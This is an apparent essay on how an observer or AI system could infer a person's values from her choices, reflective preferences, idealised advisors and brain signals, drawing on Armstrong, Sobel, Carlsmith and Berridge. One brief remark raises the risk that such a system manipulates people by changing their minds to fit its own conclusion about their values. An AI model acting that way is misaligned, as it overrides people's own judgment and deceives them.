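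Another option is to rely on the person's highest-level view that is firm. An observer could test firmness by explaining a conflict to her in many ways, varying the order of the arguments and the time she has to think. Her view is firm if she nearly always reaches the same verdict. If small changes reverse it, the observer goes down a level. Many meta-preferences would complicate this test because they are conditional. *Conditional meta preferences* gives the example of wanting to adopt a philosophical position if someone offers a very convincing argument for it. A system that can argue convincingly for anything could use this wish to give her almost any view. The doubt-free Huck would also pass the test easily, so it does not protect against his case.

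A more cautious observer could act only where the levels of preference agree. The willing addict's craving would then count as a value, while the unwilling addict's craving and the doubt-free Huck's sympathy would be left undecided. That is better than a confident mistake, but it gives the observer no guidance to offer the smoker, whose levels disagree and who most wants help. Agreement is also no evidence against the sign-flipped twin, because reversing every level at once preserves the agreement between them.

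The levels could in principle go on forever, and an observer can deal with this in two ways. One is to treat higher preferences as generators of the preferences below them. Since the same mind does the judging at every level, the observer looks for a set of preferences that would approve of itself. The other is to treat higher preferences as patches. The observer starts with the smoker's ordinary preferences, removes the preference for cigarettes, and then perhaps allows one at weddings because the smoker thinks a total ban is self-righteous. This works if the corrections shrink quickly enough that ignoring the distant levels does little harm. Patches stay closer to what the person is like now, but they depend on getting the starting point roughly right. With generators, an error in how she judges can affect every preference.

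Steiner compares following one's meta-preferences to water running downhill. Acting on them changes a person, which changes her meta-preferences, which changes her again. The process may stop early, like water settling in a nearby lake, and leave her a slightly more consistent version of herself. It may also continue until almost nothing of her remains, like water reaching the ocean, where many quite different people would end up. Steiner admits that the comparison is limited because people can change in sudden jumps.

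### Preferences that refer to themselves

Ordering the levels works only if each preference refers to those below it. "Give simple preferences less weight" is itself a simple preference, so it applies to itself. Suppose it starts with a weight of 1 and reduces the weight of every simple preference by an amount equal to its own weight, w. At full weight it cancels itself. At zero weight it cancels nothing, so it should have kept its full weight. The only stable value satisfies

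w = 1 − w

which gives a half. The opposite preference, to give simple preferences more weight, has no stable value, because w = 1 + w has no solution. It would strengthen itself without limit.

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* prevents this by not letting any preference change its own weight. But two preferences can still undermine each other. A woman with a strict upbringing may want to ignore whatever it taught her, while the upbringing taught her to ignore rebellious wishes. Whichever preference the system considers first can cancel the other. The essay proposes averaging the results over every possible order, which in this case leaves each preference with half its weight. This gives a definite answer, but it may not match how she sees herself.

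A more ordinary kind of self-reference arises because people dislike being told what they want. If one of the walker's preferences is to reject whatever answer a system gives about what she wants, no answer can be correct. She may buy a doughnut if the system tells her she truly prefers the café, and go to the café if it tells her she prefers the doughnut.

The same essay suggests that if she would object equally to every answer, the system may as well ignore the objection, since it doesn't favour any answer. If she would object more to some answers than to others, the system can treat the objection as one consideration among many. Ignoring an equal objection seems too hasty, because someone who objects equally to every answer may be objecting to having a machine assign her values at all. The system could respect that by leaving the question open, an option the comparison between answers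 leaves out.

She might mind less if she had helped to work out the answer, such as by correcting a first draft. Other people want to agree with whatever the system concludes about them. This is dangerous because the system can satisfy that wish by changing their minds to fit its answer instead of finding the right one.

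## What a fully informed self would want

A wish about one's own desires can rest on a mistake of fact. Someone may want to lose her taste for coffee only because she wrongly believes that it damages her heart. Several philosophers therefore hold that a person's good is whatever an idealised advisor would want for her. The advisor is an imagined version of the person who has full information and reasons soundly. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. A version of her who knew this would advise against the marriage, so her actual wish is a poor guide to her good.

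### Three versions of the account

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton asked instead what a person would want herself to want if she looked at her present situation with full information and made no errors in her thinking or her choice of means. In 1994 Michael Smith asked what a fully rational version of her would want her actual self to do. For Smith, being fully rational means having true beliefs and a coherent set of desires. He expected all fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given circumstances.

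Railton and Smith both ask what the advisor wants for the actual person, which can differ from what the advisor wants for herself. An online essay co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self has no wish to look it up, because she already knows. Similarly, an advisor immune to temptation would take the short route past the doughnut shop herself. But she would want the actual walker to take the detour, which is only two minutes longer, because she knows the walker can't resist the doughnuts. An assistant that copied the advisor's own choice would send the walker past the shop.

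| Account | The doughnut was a mistake if… | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | her craving would fade after she vividly imagined both meals many times | which facts she should imagine, and how |
| Railton | her informed self would rather she had wanted the café | whether her informed self still prefers what is close at hand |
| Smith | coherence requires her to give up the wish she had at the shop door | why she should give up that wish and not the earlier one |

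Suppose the walker has eaten both meals dozens of times. Her lapse then has little to do with ignorance, so more facts may not change it. Seeing some facts vividly, such as in a film of a doughnut being digested, would probably put her off. But a film of a salad being digested might put her off the café, and nobody would conclude that she had never really liked salad. We therefore have to judge which facts are relevant before we can apply Brandt's test.

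### Why actual wishes are not enough

On all these accounts, things are good for a person because she wants them. David Enoch objected in 2005 that anyone who believes this has no reason to improve those wants first. He compared improving them to charging a watch's battery. We charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks the time better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if informed desires are better because they detect what is good for a person, then what is good for her doesn't depend on her desires.

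Sobel replies that there is a fact about what each option would be like for the person, and the advisor has to get it right. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers clean her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry and vary the order, so that something like a trace of toothpaste doesn't distort the result. They don't need to know in advance which flavour should win. On this view, a desire based on a false picture of something is not a desire for that thing as it is.

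Enoch also argued that only a person's actual desires connect her good to who she is. Railton had wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating" to her. But as Sobel says, people don't feel alienated when they learn they would love a flavour they have never tried, and visitors to a town happily ask the locals where to eat. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

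I think Sobel's reply works for the sweetheart and ice cream cases. It is weaker for the walker, who already forecasts both meals accurately. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification if it does not improve the forecast. Removing the walker's steep preference for whatever is near would change how she weighs the two meals but not what she expects of them, so this idealisation needs a different defence.

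### Whether one person could know every life

The forecast is harder to provide when the options are whole lives. Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati argued that nobody can understand, from a single viewpoint, every life a person might lead. Some experiences can only be understood by having them, and having one can rule out another. For instance, an advisor who has experienced many of a person's possible first kisses can no longer learn what another would be like for someone who has never kissed anybody. Similarly, an advisor to the nurse who is thinking of becoming a carpenter would have to know what thirty years of each job would be like for someone who had never done the other.

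Perhaps the advisor could live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would work, because suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view is not much like living it, and the process might drive the advisor mad. An advisor who had known far better lives might also conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, much as people might think they would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage. A person also changes over time, so she has a different advisor at each age, and these advisors may disagree.

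One possible reply is to require less than full information. Sobel notes that the philosopher David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination. That seems enough for choosing between two meals, where the objection is weak, but the objection is much stronger in the case of the nurse, who needs advice more.

David Velleman and Don Loeb raised a related difficulty, which affects even small choices. How information is presented, or in what order, can change what a person ends up wanting. A smoker could learn the risk of lung cancer from a percentage, a photograph or a conversation with a dying patient. All three may be accurate, but they are unlikely to have the same effect, and "vivid exposure to the facts" doesn't specify which one to use. There are also many possible orders, since just ten facts can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.

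The ice-cream testers control for order by varying the sequence of samples. That works because the tongue recovers between spoonfuls, whereas a person persuaded by one argument reads the next one differently. An observer with enough computing power could simulate a fresh copy of the nurse for each order of the arguments and average the results. But if half the copies end up devoted to nursing and half to carpentry, the average describes a nurse who is lukewarm about both, even though no copy felt that way.

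### The version proposed for AI

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. A very capable AI system would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...". The last condition brings in wishes about which desires to have, the kind Frankfurt described. The system would act only where the resulting wishes agree. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about the best pizza toppings.

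In their essay, crazy88 and a co-author point out that this proposal has a more modest purpose than the philosophers' accounts. Yudkowsky wanted a way for a machine to find out what people value, not a definition of value, so the proposal can tolerate some error. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, starting from different ages and following different paths, and giving some of them seats in a parliament where they negotiate their disagreements by voting and trading. One commenter on the essay goes further, saying that the number of voices should be limited only by how many the available hardware can model.

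The parliament avoids the amnesia problem because no member has to live every life and forget it. But no member can compare all the lives, and if most paths drive the person mad, most members chosen at random would be mad. The essay leaves open whether the members might still decide that the actual person is better off dead.

The system first has to construct an informed version of the person, and another comment describes how. Suppose a woman reaches for a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. The system models how she decides, replaces her beliefs about the world with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. It now predicts that she wants water. This works if the system can separate her values from her beliefs and her way of planning, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour does not reveal how to separate them.

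In the walker's case, correcting the planner in the sensible account gives an advisor who wants her to go to the café, while correcting it in the sign-flipped account gives one who prefers the doughnut. The system therefore has to choose between the two accounts before it corrects the planner.

The system could avoid correcting the planner by giving the actual walker all the facts and recording what she says. But both accounts predict her answer too, so the system would still have to assume that she means what she says.

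### Many procedures and no obvious winner

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that people can idealise themselves in many ways and that none of these ways has special authority. He considered three places to look for one that does.

Facts about the world might single out a procedure, and full information seems the best candidate. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants a universe of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, but it can't explain why to an ordinary human and only compares it vaguely to abstract jazz. Carlsmith himself would have been happy with puppies playing in the grass. By hypothesis he would agree with the larger version if he became it, but he can't tell from that whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong. Facts also don't settle conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake. If the nurse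 can't work out from what she knows now how much security is worth compared with satisfying work, more knowledge of the same kind may not help.

A second possibility is to use her own views about how to improve herself. But people are often torn about this too, and treating their views as final would mean that nobody could be wrong about how to improve themselves. Some people would choose a procedure that locked in their present beliefs before they learned anything.

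That suggests asking which procedure she would choose if she were idealised, but this is circular, because idealising her already requires a procedure. Nor is a procedure justified just because the person it produces would approve of it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as the moment she learned what matters. Carlsmith's more ordinary example is a novel that contains nothing false but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Its readers approve of having read it, but an altruist who hears about its effect may reasonably choose not to read it.

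A defender can hope that most reasonable procedures give roughly the same result. Carlsmith takes this hope seriously, and adds that even versions of a person who disagree will have something in common. Hardly any versions of him, for example, would want to spend their lives eating bricks. I think this agreement is the most useful part of the approach, because it can rule out terrible mistakes without an exact definition of the ideal. It helps less when two of the nurse's plausible advisors recommend different jobs. Carlsmith concludes that such advisors are only candidates, and that a person has to decide which of them to trust. Armstrong does not seek an ideal version of a person's values.

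### Removing the errors

Many economists have tried something less ambitious. They identify which of a person's choices resulted from faulty reasoning and reconstruct what she would have chosen without the faults. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that it treats each person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that distorts the agent's decisions, so removing the shell should reveal consistent preferences. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

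In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others were given the mug first and asked what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug or with money, so the difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether the higher price is too high or the lower one too low.

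Infante and colleagues then imagine a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They give him the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi, a computer's memory and all the information anyone has published. The improved Joe knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health, but he still feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently. If the facts don't settle which is better for him, all things considered, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Someone could insist that a rational person must have a fixed preference, but Joe would then have to invent one, and it would not be a preference the original Joe already had.

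Infante and colleagues argue against equating the inner agent with System 2, psychologists' name for the slow, deliberate side of human thinking. They say System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic side and mainly supports it. There is no particular reason to expect System 2 to produce consistent preferences by itself.

They accept purification where an uncontroversial standard exists. Households that overpay for identical electricity have made a mistake, since we can safely assume they would rather pay less. They also allow a doctor who must decide for an unconscious patient to adjust the patient's inconsistent survey answers until they fit a workable model, but the doctor should regard this as tidying the data, not as discovering what the patient wanted all along. Their argument is strongest where knowing the facts would not settle the choice. It is less persuasive for the woman with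 the bleach, who plainly has a preference that the improved version of her could act on.

*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) defends purifying a person's preferences by asking what she would prefer if her beliefs, intentions and preferences were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to those she has now. This assumes no inner agent and need not describe any process in her head. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is hers, but intends to eat the cake. Changing the last intention makes her coherent, so her purified preference is for fruit.

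Dropping her intention to stay healthy would also make her coherent with only one change, and she would then prefer the cake. Beck proposes to break such ties with commonplaces about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. These commonplaces can count as evidence because Beck, following Hausman and Michael McPherson, treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, not as what makes it good for her. If the woman were coherent and still consistently preferred cake, her preference would outweigh the commonplace about health.

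The proposal also needs the principle that good evidence about what benefits the coherent version of her is good evidence about what benefits the real woman. Someone might object that the real woman, given an apple, would just swap it for a chocolate bar. Beck answers that this affects how to help her, and that persuading her may work better than handing her the apple, but the apple could still be better for her.

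I find this more believable than the inner agent. But it replaces a doubtful claim about psychology with several judgments about which attitudes must fit together, how to count changes, and which commonplaces to trust. For the walker, giving up the plan to eat at the café seems as small a change as giving up the decision to buy a doughnut. If a commonplace about healthy eating breaks the tie, the verdict comes from other people's views of what is good for her.

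### Relevant information and correct reasoning

An observer may not be able to specify the "relevant information" without taking sides, because advisors could disagree about whether the smell at the shop door informs the walker or distracts her. An advisor who wanted a fair comparison might bring a hot plate over from the café so that she could smell both meals. These advisors may agree on every fact about the food, her sense of smell and her appetite, and still disagree about which of her states of mind to trust.

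What counts as correct reasoning also depends on a normative assumption. Leonard Savage, who helped develop the standard theory of choice under risk, at first gave the common pair of answers to Allais's two problems, which violates the theory's axioms. After reconsidering the gambles in light of those axioms, he changed his second answer and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that this shows only that someone who accepts the axioms can find preferences that satisfy them. An advisor who rejected the axioms could keep both original answers.

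Standards from fields where people can check their answers may not carry over to values. Physicists favour simple theories because such theories have often made correct predictions, and Carlsmith asks why it should follow that an advisor should prefer simple values. If a person's idealised wishes determine her good, there is no separate answer against which to check whether simple values are right.

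For the walker, the disagreement is about how much delay should matter. At the shop door, an advisor who ignores delay recommends walking on to the café, while one who thinks it reasonable to care most about the next few minutes recommends the doughnut. Neither has a false belief or makes an arithmetic error, so deciding which of them is reasoning correctly requires a normative assumption.

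## Values read from the workings of the brain

The assumptions considered so far all start from what a person does, says or feels. An observer could also try to examine how her brain produces her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof does not rule this out, because it concerns only her policy. Two people's brains could produce the same policy in different ways, just as two programs can print the same answers after different calculations. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong accepts that two such people may therefore have different preferences, even though nobody could tell them apart by watching.

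Inspecting a mechanism does not always reveal its values, since the device that presses one of two buttons could be fully inspected and its values were still unclear. But a brain has much more internal structure, and Armstrong argues that with enough structure, only a few interpretations of the parts make sense.

### Two reasons to call a bet

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the idea with a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Each player combines two private cards with five shared cards: a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, so she has three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is one of the 990 pairs he could hold, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards.

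She may want the money and expect to win it, because the cards make defeat very unlikely. She may instead want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. In that case she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and calls in order to lose. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Either way, she acts rationally given what she believes. Two short programs produce the same call:

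| | Program after money | Program after Bob's affection |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | The cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Estimate in this hand | 99.9% | Low, say 10% |
| Rule | Call if above 50% | Call if below 50% |

Reading the program that Alice runs and watching her in other situations, such as when she glimpses Bob's cards, would help us infer what she wants, but we would still need a normative assumption. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a follow-up about non-human versions of Alice, points out that an agent could want Bob's love and still act in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We ignore this possibility because such an agent does not fit our idea of a human being, and that idea is already a normative assumption.

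Reading the program works only if its labels mean what they seem to mean. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* raises this problem for the number that Alice computes from Bob's behaviour. Suppose the number falls as Bob looks more confident, and Alice calls when it is low. If she takes his confidence at face value, a low number means she expects to lose, so she is trying to lose when she calls. If she thinks he is a bluffer, a low number means she expects to win, so she is trying to take his money.

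How the number changes elsewhere in the program could settle what it means. If it also rose when Alice's own cards were better, or moved in the right direction whenever Bob revealed his cards, it would look much more like an estimate of her chance of winning.

A part of the program can also be about something and still be badly wrong. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice pick the word "dolphin", but she picks "New York", and her guesses get worse with each correction. Suppose her guesses come from a larger model of Bob, which becomes active whenever she sees him or thinks about him. Then it is more reasonable to conclude that she is trying to understand him and failing than that she is losing on purpose.

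### Labelling the parts

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. Black-box access reveals only its policy. White-box access also reveals its algorithm, including its parts and how information passes between them. Structured white-box access also labels each part with its role, such as "beliefs" or "preferences". Each level adds information missing from the one before, since many algorithms produce the same policy and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm.

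A diagram of the walker's mind could have three boxes. What she sees feeds into two of them, "beliefs" and "preferences", and both feed into the third, an "action selector". The first two boxes have the same arrows going in and out, so the diagram would be just as accurate with their labels swapped. Her record of which shops are open would then be labelled a preference, and her fondness for the café would be labelled a belief about the town.

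The boundaries can also move. If the first two boxes shrink until they only pass information along, the action selector contains everything else, and the result is close to the indifferent planner. If the "preferences" box expands to contain nearly everything, the result resembles the greedy planner and its anti-greedy counterpart. These diagrams are simpler than the sensible one because they don't have to specify where the real boundaries lie. One reader objected that dividing a program into modules usually makes it shorter. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens it most probably doesn't separate preferences from everything else.

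His remedy is to add requirements for what we label a preference. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs. When the walker sees a "closed" sign on the café, the box that records opening hours should change immediately, and the box that records how much she likes the café should hardly change. This rules out the swap. Other requirements could be that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises, or that shouting and a red face indicate anger. Somebody has to supply each requirement, because the mechanism comes without labels.

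The requirement about speed does not rule out the sign-flipped version. If we negate every stored value and say that the action selector picks the lowest, the stored values change just as slowly.

The search for the right box may also be misguided. A reader suggested that onlookers might calculate preferences from many features of the mechanism, without the mechanism ever calculating them. Commentators can similarly describe a football team's style of play, though no player contains it. Armstrong, who already regards preferences as an interpretation, replied that they might still turn out to be a natural way to divide up the mechanism, once someone has defined them carefully. This is a reasonable hope, but whoever writes the definition then partly decides what the search will find.

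Even with a clear definition, the observer would still have to work out whose preferences they had found. Armstrong proposes looking for judgments of better and worse within a person's mental models, and he develops this into a method for combining partial preferences. But a commenter on the follow-up essay points out that people also model one another. When the walker thinks about a friend who loves doughnuts, her brain may represent doughnuts as good, but that judgment is her friend's. The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to read such models from a brain within ten years. Armstrong conceded that, for the moment, his appeals to neuroscience were mainly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum.

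### Signals of value

Neuroscientists have found brain activity that might deserve the "preferences" label. Much of it is in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. Researchers usually measure it with fMRI scans, which use changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, activity in these regions reflects how much people value money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. When people traded money for the sight of attractive faces, activity in the back part of this area varied with the rate at which they were willing to trade.

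These findings led to the common-currency hypothesis, which is that the brain compares very different options, such as a coat and a concert ticket, by converting them to a single scale. There is fairly good evidence for some kind of shared signal. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment in which activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected what people would pay for snacks, trinkets and gambles over money. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* cites a combined analysis of many studies, in which several regions responded to the value of rewards but only this one did so for each type of reward separately.

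Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, asked people to choose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard. A program trained to read a lottery's value from brain activity when people saw it could also read the value when they heard it, and vice versa. However, brain areas that process sight and sound were also sensitive to value, so an observer who wants to read a person's values has several signals to choose from.

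It is also unclear what the signals represent. Some brain regions may respond to how important an option is, whether good or bad, rather than how good it is. *The utility of goods or actions* (2022) examines a dispute about whether the brain assigns value to a peach or to the act of grasping it. If the signal is about actions, it may be highest for whatever a person is about to do, and an observer who treated it as her reward function would infer something close to the degenerate pair in which she values whatever she did.

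*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2014) is the best demonstration that such signals can stand in for choices. The researchers recorded participants' brain responses to various items while they were not making any decisions, and built a statistical model relating these responses to choices. They then used the model to predict choices that had not been used to build it, both for new items and for new groups of people. They judged the predictions accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible, a weaker claim than that a scan can replace a choice.

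The approach could be useful where a person's choices are missing or hard to interpret, as with the mother who has been offered a job with longer hours. An observer could scan her brain while she considered each option. But Smith and colleagues predicted only what people would choose. With a perfect version of their model, an observer could predict that the walker will buy a doughnut when she reaches the shop and still not know whether buying it was a mistake.

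### Where the word "value" comes from

Researchers have to calibrate brain scans against behaviour, the same evidence that raised the problem, because scans don't measure value directly. *Under construction*, a review of how the frontal lobes contribute to decisions, explains that laboratories typically measure value by what people bid for an item or how they rate it. *Representations of Value in the Brain* is more explicit and defines value as something that "has to be revealed through an agent's actions". A value signal is then whatever brain activity rises and falls with those bids, ratings or choices.

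What a brain scan shows about someone's values depends on the assumption behind the evidence used to calibrate it. If researchers calibrate a scan with purchases the walker makes while she can smell frying dough, they will look for activity that is higher for doughnuts than for café meals, and the scan will indicate that she values doughnuts more. If they use the choices she makes at her front door, different activity may fit better and indicate that she values café meals more. They could use her ratings instead of her choices, but they would then be assuming that her sincere answers are true.

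Even the sign of the signal depends on calibration. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* describes an experiment in which people made choices about delayed and risky rewards, for themselves and for another person. The researchers calculated how much more valuable the chosen option was than the rejected one. The greater this difference, the higher the activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the lower the activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies above it. We call the first relationship positive and the second negative because we assume that people tend to choose what they value more. The recordings are equally consistent with the opposite assumption, that people choose what they value less, in which case activity in the dorsomedial region rises with value.

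The same experiment gives some support to the worry about whose preferences a scan detects. Signal strength differed between choices for oneself and choices for the other person only in a more targeted analysis. An observer who found a strong signal for doughnuts might therefore be unable to tell whether the walker wanted one or was thinking of buying one for her friend.

A calibrated scan can still be useful, because it can carry information from situations where we trust people's choices to situations where we don't. Suppose a signal closely follows what people bid for chocolate in ordinary conditions. They then hear an irrelevant high number and bid more, but the signal stays the same. This would suggest that the number affects the bid after the brain has assessed the chocolate, which supports calling its influence a bias. Someone who thinks the number made people want the chocolate more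 could reply that the signal measures only part of that desire. We would learn from the scan where in the brain the number has its effect, but we would still have to decide whether an effect at that stage counts as a mistake.

Some economists reject the whole approach. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2008) oppose the claim, which they associate with neuroeconomics (the field that combines economics with brain research), that evidence about the brain can confirm or refute economic models. They argue that these models predict only what people choose, not what happens in their heads, so only choices can be evidence against them. Critics reply that economists who test their models against data often model the process behind a choice. This dispute matters less here, because the sensible account of the walker and its sign-flipped twin already predict the same choices.

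The other claim is that economists should judge how well off people are by their "true utility", meaning what makes them happy, instead of by the utility that explains their choices. Gul and Pesendorfer see no good reason to abandon the standard approach, which counts a person as better off with what she would choose. They are right that brain research does not provide a neutral replacement, since its measures of value depend on choices or reports. But the standard approach is not neutral either, because it makes the normative assumption that people's choices are correct, even when those choices conflict, as the walker's do.

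In *(F)utility Exposed*, Fumagalli (2018) goes further, arguing that there are serious obstacles to measuring utility accurately from the brain, and that even accurate measures could not give decision theory the foundation some authors want. The second point matters more for inferring values, because better scanners would not resolve it.

### Wanting without liking

A good theory of how the brain works might reduce the need for calibration by identifying what each part does. In one of the best-known attempts, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something from liking it, which people usually treat as the same thing. Wanting is the motivation to pursue a reward, and it depends heavily on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Liking is the pleasure of having the reward. Rats with almost no dopamine make no effort to eat and will starve next to their food, but they still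 lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths. In people with addictions, wanting a drug can increase while liking it does not.

An observer who could measure both wanting and liking would understand the walker better. If the smell of frying greatly increases how much she wants a doughnut but not how much she enjoys it, her lapse looks more like a mistake. But we would still need to assume that liking is a better guide to her values than wanting. A system that relied only on liking would miss things people value without enjoying them, such as keeping a tedious promise or providing for their children after their own death.

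It is also unclear how to help someone whose wanting and liking diverge. A comment under Muehlhauser (2012), *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, gives the hypothetical example of Kelly, who can't stop thinking about pickle milkshakes but would find one disgusting. A helper could tell her that she wouldn't like one, get rid of the craving, find a similar drink that she would enjoy, alter her tongue so that she likes pickle milkshakes, or let her try one and learn from it. Measurements of wanting and liking would confirm that she has a problem but would not show which solution is best for her.

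### Three systems that assign value

The essay itself concerns a different division. Luke Muehlhauser describes a theory on which at least three systems in the brain assign values to a person's options and compete to determine what she does:

- The model-based system works out what each action will lead to and how good the result would be.
- The model-free system, which produces habits, repeats what has worked before. A rat that has learned to press a lever for cheese keeps pressing it after someone poisons the cheese, because the habit contains no information about what the lever delivers.
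- The Pavlovian system approaches attractive things and withdraws from unpleasant ones. Animals go towards food even when an experimenter has arranged for it to move away as they approach.

All three systems can affect the walker's route. Her plan takes her to the café, habit turns her left at the usual corner, and the smell draws her into the doughnut shop. Muehlhauser suggests that, on reflection, he might accept the preferences of the model-based system as his real values and reject the output of the other two as crude shortcuts. Under this normative assumption, the walker's turn and the doughnut are clearly errors. By itself, the assumption doesn't rule out the sign-flipped twin, whose model-based system plans just as carefully to bring about what she dislikes.

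Yudkowsky told Muehlhauser that he would be suspicious of this answer because it would make extrapolating people's wishes much easier, and then someone would say, "Ha ha! Love and friendship were actually in the other two!", meaning the two systems that Muehlhauser proposed to ignore. Another reader had a similar worry about himself. He often noticed himself thinking coldly about moral questions, but strong feelings had kept him from acting on those thoughts, and he wondered whether the feelings came from the ignored systems. Huckleberry Finn would be in a similar position if his sympathy for Jim were automatic and his plan to report Jim came from careful thought.

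The model-based system also needs a way to evaluate results, which may come from elsewhere. A later comment under the essay applies one account of the brain to the three systems. On this account, the Pavlovian system provides the only basic signal of value, and the rest of the brain learns to predict it. If this is right, discarding the Pavlovian system would also remove the source of the values in the model-based system, which Muehlhauser wants to keep.

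The division may not be that clean in any case. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that Pavlovian reactions can themselves be model-based. In one experiment, rats learned to avoid a lever that signalled a squirt of intensely salty water. When the experimenters made them crave salt, the rats approached the lever at once. A stored memory of past results could not have produced this change, because the salt had never tasted good to them before.

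Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, is more sceptical. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he argues that it is hard to infer algorithms from the behaviour they produce, and that researchers fill the gap with convenient concepts. He says the distinction between model-based and model-free learning comes from AI and is an obvious one for programmers to draw, whether or not it applies to the brain. His objection resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the labels on the three systems come largely from experiments on behaviour.

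### Looking for the brain's objective

Byrnes also describes a case in which the labels are easier to justify. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers an AI system whose designers built one component to model the world and another to judge how good things are. The designers may be unable to interpret the contents of either component, but they can point to both in the computer's memory. If the brain has a similar design, an observer who understood that design could locate a person's values without first deciding which of her choices to trust.

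In reinforcement learning, a critic is a component that estimates how good a situation is likely to turn out. *Human preferences as RL critic values* identifies a person's preferences with the estimates of a critic in her brain. This would rule out the sign-flipped twin by definition, because a higher estimate is one that makes her more inclined to pursue something. But a critic learns from past rewards, so a smoker's critic presumably gives cigarettes a high estimate, and an observer who relied on it would conclude that the smoker values smoking.

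The observer could instead look for the innate reward signals that train the critic. These signals are closer to what evolution built into everyone than to what a particular person cares about. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against assuming that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. For example, few people who use contraception regard it as a mistake.

A weaker assumption is that reward is evidence about a person's values but is not identical to them. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* proposes reward as the link between facts and values. On this view, a person can enjoy a drink and still decide that her enjoyment was misleading after learning that someone had drugged it. This fits how people talk about their pleasures better than equating reward with value does. It also means that an observer needs to know which rewards to discount. Most people would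 discount the pleasure of the drugged drink, but they would disagree about the pleasure of a doughnut that the walker had not planned to eat.

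## Combining partial preferences into one utility function

A doughnut the walker enjoyed, a plan she abandoned and a craving she disowns may all be evidence of what she values, but they conflict. In 2019 Armstrong set out a research agenda for turning such evidence into a single utility function, meaning a reward function that covers every possible state of the world and of the person herself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he divides the work into finding partial preferences and combining them. People mostly argue about how to combine them, but he thinks finding them matters more because that step defines what a preference is.

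### Finding the pieces

The utility function is built from partial preferences, which are comparisons, within a person's mental model, of situations that differ in one respect. Someone on her way to the cinema may picture going with a friend and going alone, and prefer the idea of company. Her mental model contains the film, herself and the friend, and leaves out nearly everything else. In *A theory of human values*, Armstrong also counts as partial preferences judgments that an action was a mistake or that someone behaved foolishly.

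The walker has at least three partial preferences. At her front door, she pictures both meals and prefers the one at the café. At the shop door, she pictures eating a hot doughnut now or walking for three more minutes, and prefers the doughnut. Afterwards, she pictures having walked past the shop and thinks that would have been better.

Treating these comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption, and Armstrong says that he chose it and that nothing in the universe compels it. He argues that people generally know when they are lying, because what they say differs from what they are picturing, so the picture seems closer to what they want than their words are. The assumption also avoids the result he proved with Mindermann, which concerns only behaviour. It rules out the zero reward and the reward for whatever she did, because she pictured having walked past as better. It rules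 out the sign-flipped reward only if the observer can tell which mark in her brain means "better", and reading those marks requires further assumptions.

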